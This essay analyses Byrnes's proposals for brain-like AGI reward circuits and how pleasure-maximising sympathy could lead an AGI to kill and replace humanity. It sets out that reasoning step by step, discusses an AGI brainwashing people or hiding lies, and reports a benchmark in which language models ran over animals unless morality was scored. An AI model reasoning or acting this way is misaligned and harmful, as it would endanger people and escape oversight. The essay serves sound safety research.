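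Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation algorithms are similar to those of the human brain. He imagines that someone has already built one that cares about nobody, and that its programmers ask him what to do.

### A reward for other people's pleasure

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical score called a reward and becomes more inclined to do whatever led to high scores. Byrnes thinks the brain works this way. According to Asterisk's summary of his view, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, one part of the brain learns from experience, while a mostly hardwired part sets the rewards that shape the learning. The hardwired part makes food rewarding when we are hungry and makes pain unpleasant. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function themselves, and Byrnes considers this their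 most important decision.

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit deep in the human brain produces much of our social behaviour. *Social drives 1* divides its output into four kinds of reward, two of which he would copy into an AGI. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's pleasure and displeasure at a friend's displeasure. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about *you*, so it makes you want people to like and admire you. The other two make us enjoy our enemies' suffering and pick fights with them, and he would leave them out if possible. The circuit is a hypothesis, and he says in the comments on *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy.

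Sympathy Reward doesn't require the other person to be present. Byrnes compares it to fear of spiders. If you see a big spider and close your eyes, you don't relax, because believing it is nearby is also unpleasant. Similarly, believing that a distant friend is miserable is enough to make you feel bad.

But Sympathy Reward depends on your thinking about the friend and on how she *seems* to be doing. So it also gives people a motive to avoid thinking about suffering, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes compares this with litter in a park. You might pick up one piece, but if a dumpster's worth covers the grass, you will probably sit somewhere else.

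### From sympathy to replacement

Byrnes doesn't discuss the replaceability argument, but his model supplies its first steps. The rest are inferences from the model:

1. The AGI gets a positive reward when it thinks someone is feeling pleasure, and a negative one when it thinks someone is feeling displeasure. (Byrnes)
2. It therefore learns to want humans, and perhaps animals, to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. (Byrnes)
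3. A person who dies painlessly and without warning feels no displeasure about it, so her death gives the AGI no suffering to react to. (Inference)
4. She also stops feeling pleasure, and the AGI counts this as a loss. (Inference)
5. New minds that feel as much pleasure as she would have felt make up for the loss, and happier minds more than make up for it. (Inference)
6. If the same resources produce more pleasure in new minds than in humans, an AGI with enough power and no other motive replaces the humans. (Inference, though Byrnes describes a similar ending)

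An AGI that reasoned this way would behave like a utilitarian who holds the total view. Killing the woman in the example would remove 400 units of happiness, but replacing her with a successor who has 500 would leave the AGI 100 units happier.

Byrnes says the AGI might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He says this is not the worst possible future, but he doesn't want it and thinks the vast majority of people would agree. He wants people to be able to go on living a normal life if they would like to.

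Only the hedonium ending involves replacement, since people on heroin drips are still alive. Suppose the drip gives the woman 50 units of pleasure a year for forty years, a total of 2,000, and the energy and materials that keep her alive could instead produce hedonium with 20,000 units of pleasure. An AGI that wants there to be as much pleasure as possible will kill her, while one that wants existing people to feel as much pleasure as possible will keep her on the drip. Human sympathy is more like the second desire, because we feel it mainly for particular people we like, and more strongly for those who seem important to us. But Byrnes describes the resulting desire as impersonal, and an AGI might well generalise from the people it knows to pleasure wherever it occurs.

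The fifth step has a different weakness. It requires the AGI to feel sympathy for the new minds. Byrnes thinks we have innate detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that these explain why we sympathise easily with our families and not at all with bacteria. Hedonium has no face for such detectors to respond to. He also thinks a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so an AGI with human-like detectors might lose interest in hedonium if it never seemed like somebody.

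Digital minds that smiled and talked would hold the AGI's interest much better. They might not even need to be conscious. Byrnes worries that an AGI could waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears, and by the same mistake it could replace us with machines that seem delighted but feel nothing. Even someone who holds the total view would consider that a catastrophe.

Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to care about people and not animals, and to let animals benefit because people mostly want them treated well. This would make the AGI less likely to replace us with Singer's happy mice, but it would not protect us from being replaced by artificial people.

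Someone might object to the third step that the mere thought of killing the woman might be painful to the AGI. Most of us would find it painful, but partly because we would imagine her terror, and the AGI would know that she wasn't going to feel any. If the thought still bothered it, it could think about her happy successor instead.

### How approval protects people

Byrnes sees the same pull towards maximising pleasure in humans. Sympathy gives us some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put her into an experience machine, which simulates a blissful life, even though she has refused. He also cites the historical use of lobotomies. We mostly don't want to do such things, and he thinks this is because Approval Reward usually outweighs sympathy.

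In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes explains that Approval Reward is strongest when you and another person are interacting and paying attention to each other. If the other person seems pleased, you feel good. With experience, people also come to enjoy imagining how they would look to people they admire, and they take pride in being honest or respecting other people's wishes.

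An AGI with this kind of pride could refuse to kill the woman because she wants to live, even though she would never feel the loss. Singer once tried to show that killing persons is wrong by appealing to the same desire, whereas Byrnes is predicting what would motivate the AGI.

Approval has a weakness as a safeguard, because an AGI that killed everyone at once would leave no humans to disapprove. It could also design successors who adored it. If it wanted only to have admirers, Approval Reward could become another motive for replacing us. The safeguard therefore depends on whether the AGI's pride would last when nobody could judge it.

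### Does pride need an audience?

Byrnes went back and forth on this question and presents his thoughts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist first argues that a superintelligent machine that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adulation than is now possible. A desire to be honest may not be much safer. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable.

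The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this motive can't just be a plan for winning approval. The pessimist answers that people start behaving badly or strangely when they have no social contact, or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". The optimist also suggests that the need for real approval might be a setting that programmers could change.

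The example of one leader who had critics and rivals is weak evidence about a machine that has neither. The optimist can make a stronger argument from Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't mind. Yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. He seems to care more about seeing himself as honest than about other people's opinions.

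Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with certain design choices. He is wary of relying on praise from admired people, since an AGI will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the AGI already enjoys. If it hates being confused and loves understanding things, it might learn to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

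Pride in honesty could make it harder for an AGI to replace humans, though it would not by itself stop the AGI from killing people. The third step requires that the victims not see death coming. If people asked an honest AGI about its plans, it would have to tell them or visibly refuse to answer, and either response could cause widespread terror. The AGI's sympathy would then count against the plan, but it might also decide that billions of years of bliss would outweigh a few weeks of terror.

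### Could sympathy wear pride down?

The other half of the dialogue concerns an AGI that wants hedonium but also wants to follow society's norms. The pessimist fears that the AGI will gradually change the norms until people accept hedonium, perhaps without intending to. AI safety researchers call a similar problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If you forbid one way of reaching a goal, the system finds the most similar way that you forgot to forbid. Shiller proposes that people have fewer children and raise artificial ones instead, which would replace humans without breaking any norm against killing.

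The optimist answers that the AGI's sense of virtue could be sophisticated enough for it to notice that its actions were slowly shifting human culture, and to object. The pessimist points out that human culture drifts all the time with hardly anyone planning it. The optimist agrees, but replies that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could look ahead.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, for calling pride safe because it does not aim at results and then relying on it to make the AGI protect the future. The optimist replies that Approval Reward produces both desires that aim at results and desires that do not. An AGI might care about its whole life as a story, in which it treats people decently now and also helps to bring about a good future. The pessimist grants that this sounds nice but sees no guarantee that the AGI would care enough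 about the future when the two conflicted.

The optimist then argues that the outcome depends on how strong Sympathy Reward is. If it is overwhelmingly strong, the AGI ruthlessly maximises pleasure, and if it is close to zero, it has no effect. So there should be a range in between where sympathy has an important effect without overriding everything else. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but notes that the argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting.

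The right setting may also change as the AGI becomes more powerful. Suppose its motive for replacing someone is

*strength of sympathy × extra pleasure from the replacement*

and its pride counts against replacement by a fixed 50. If the woman's successor would have 100 extra units of pleasure, the AGI spares her as long as the strength is below 0.5. If new technology makes it possible to create a successor with 100,000 extra units, the strength has to be below 0.0005. A setting that was safe in the laboratory could therefore become deadly later, even though nothing in the AGI's motives had changed.

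The optimist could answer that the AGI's pride doesn't have to be a fixed amount that enough pleasure could outweigh. A decent person rules out killing her neighbour without weighing the benefits. If the AGI's pride worked this way, it would function like McMahan's constraint on killing, and programmers would have to make sure that no amount of extra pleasure could override it.

Finally, the optimist points out that humans have both drives, and normal people don't force each other into experience machines. The pessimist agrees about the short term but suspects that humanity will drift toward them in the long run. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, though things could still go wrong in practice.

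In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's moral restraints needn't resemble ours, provided they produce safe behaviour in every situation where it could do something dangerous. But he admits that this doesn't address the worry about nearest unblocked strategies.

### How people judge killing animals and killing people

Byrnes wants to borrow from human motivation, so it matters how humans treat the far less powerful beings they sympathise with. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with 4,662 participants on harming a few to save many. The title comes from Nozick, who raised the possibility that we may sacrifice animals for a greater good but must not do this to humans.

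In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy individuals who would otherwise have lived. The victims and those saved were always the same species, but the species varied between participants. Participants rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

| Species | Average rating | Participants who said it was never right, however many it saved |
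|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

People are much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but Nozick's slogan exaggerates the difference. The average rating for pigs is less than one point above the middle of the scale, and a quarter of participants would never sacrifice them. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people recognise moral constraints on harming animals too, and that these constraints weaken as people value the victim less.

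Participants found it less unpleasant to harm animals than humans, partly because they thought animals suffered less and had simpler minds. But in other studies, the difference remained even when the animals had greater mental capacities than some humans, or when participants felt closer to the animals than to the humans.

People may also be more willing to act than they expect. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw two cages of mice attached to a shock machine. Five mice would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. In the real situation, 84% pressed the button, whereas 66% of people who read a description said they would.

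None of these dilemmas involves replacement, because the animals who benefit already exist. Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, come closer to the other half of the argument, finding that people think it is good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But someone can agree with that and still deny that a new life makes up for a killing.

Surveys show that people care a great deal about how animals are slaughtered. *Animal welfare at slaughter* surveyed 4,291 people in 14 countries and concluded that the wish to reduce animals' suffering during slaughter is a universal human tendency. Faunalytics' *Perceptions Of Animal Slaughter In 14 Countries* reports more cautiously that this concern was common in 13 of the 14. It also warns that people may have given answers that made them look good, and that 23% of the Australian participants didn't eat animals,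 about twice the national figure. *Public perception of animal welfare in Iran* surveyed 325 people, and 97.8% said it mattered to them that animals did not suffer during slaughter. Only 48.9% said they knew how slaughter was done, which fits Byrnes's point that sympathy also gives us a reason to look away.

Most people who want slaughter to be painless still accept the killing. Richmond News' *Fewer and fewer Canadians in favour of eating animals, survey reveals* (2024) reports that a majority of Canadians have no objection to using animals for food, though their unease has grown since 2019. But Faunalytics' *Public Opinion On Animal Farming* reports that half of American adults in a 2017 survey wanted an end to slaughterhouses. Since so many American adults eat meat, some respondents were probably objecting to cruelty rather than asking for a ban.

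People also object to some killings that needn't hurt. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, a review of this research, cites a Dutch study in which 78.8% of participants disagreed with the killing of day-old chicks once they had learned about it. In another Dutch study, which didn't tell participants about the drawbacks of the practice, 30% had no problem with it. In Brazil, 90% of consumers opposed killing newborn male calves. These animals die because they are unprofitable, so the waste may bother people as much as the deaths.

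### An AGI that saw us as we see animals

An AGI that felt about humans as these participants feel about pigs would be somewhat reluctant to kill us. It would try to make our deaths painless, but it would still kill us if the benefit seemed large enough. This is close to the attitude that the replaceability argument requires.

The comparison with pig farming fails in several ways, and some of the differences make the AGI more dangerous. People kill pigs mainly to eat them, and there is a limit to how much pork anyone can eat. An AGI moved by sympathy would get nothing from our bodies, so it would have no reason to farm us, but its desire for more pleasure in the universe would have no limit.

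Farmers also don't worry much about what pigs think of them, and those who treat their pigs well to win approval want it from other people. An AGI more powerful than everyone else might have no equals whose opinion it cared about, so a desire for approval would lead it to treat us well only if the approval it wanted was ours. Byrnes thinks programmers could arrange this by using software that recognises people in video to choose whose approval the AGI finds rewarding.

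We protect humans more than animals partly out of loyalty to our own species. An AGI belongs to no species, but its designers could give it the same bias towards humans, as Byrnes suggests. Unlike pigs, we can also say that we want to go on living. This would make no difference to an AGI with only Sympathy Reward if our deaths were painless and unforeseen, but it could matter to one that took pride in respecting people's wishes.

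### Tests of language models

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask language models whether killing someone painlessly is acceptable if an equally happy being takes the victim's place. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a different question from whether either outcome would be acceptable. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most evaluations check whether models agree with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios.

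Such agreement doesn't reveal much about a brain-like AGI. Byrnes writes in the title of a July 2026 post that language models are still "mostly powered by imitative learning", meaning they mainly learn to continue text as people would. A model can give the answer most people would give without having anything like Sympathy Reward.

With that caution, models' usual answers are fairly reassuring. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models about a runaway trolley. Seven of the eight would pull a lever to divert it and reduce the number of deaths. But when saving the larger group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, six refused, one declined to choose, and only Gemini would push him. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested 15 models and found that most strongly favoured helping everyone impartially but, unlike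 a pure utilitarian, rejected harming some people as a means of helping others.

Discussion among models may weaken that refusal. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated morally difficult decisions from 1 to 7, alone or after discussing them with other models. Their ratings were more utilitarian after discussion.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, studied how models value animals. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write statements expressing a bias against animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, and kept 1,003 after reviewing and correcting them. On average, the models recognised 86% as biased but called only 34% morally wrong. In a separate test with two sinking boats, seven models saved one human instead of several animals more often than people do. The models may have been judging by mental capacity, because they showed no preference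 for humans when the capacities were equal and tended to save an animal if it was more capable than the human. This principle would be alarming in a machine much more capable than we are, because the machine could value itself above us.

Those tests measured what models *say*. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. Fuel never ran out, so sparing animals sacrificed little. Across 7,201 decisions, the share of animals run over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also the best harvester, to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could evidently use the controls.

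When the researchers told the models that their morality would count towards the score, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals. When the researchers left this out, all six killed more than 84%. This looks more like concern for approval than sympathy, since the animals were in the same danger either way. The effect was also easy to disrupt. When the researchers kept the instruction about morality but added four lines about how the tractor worked, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
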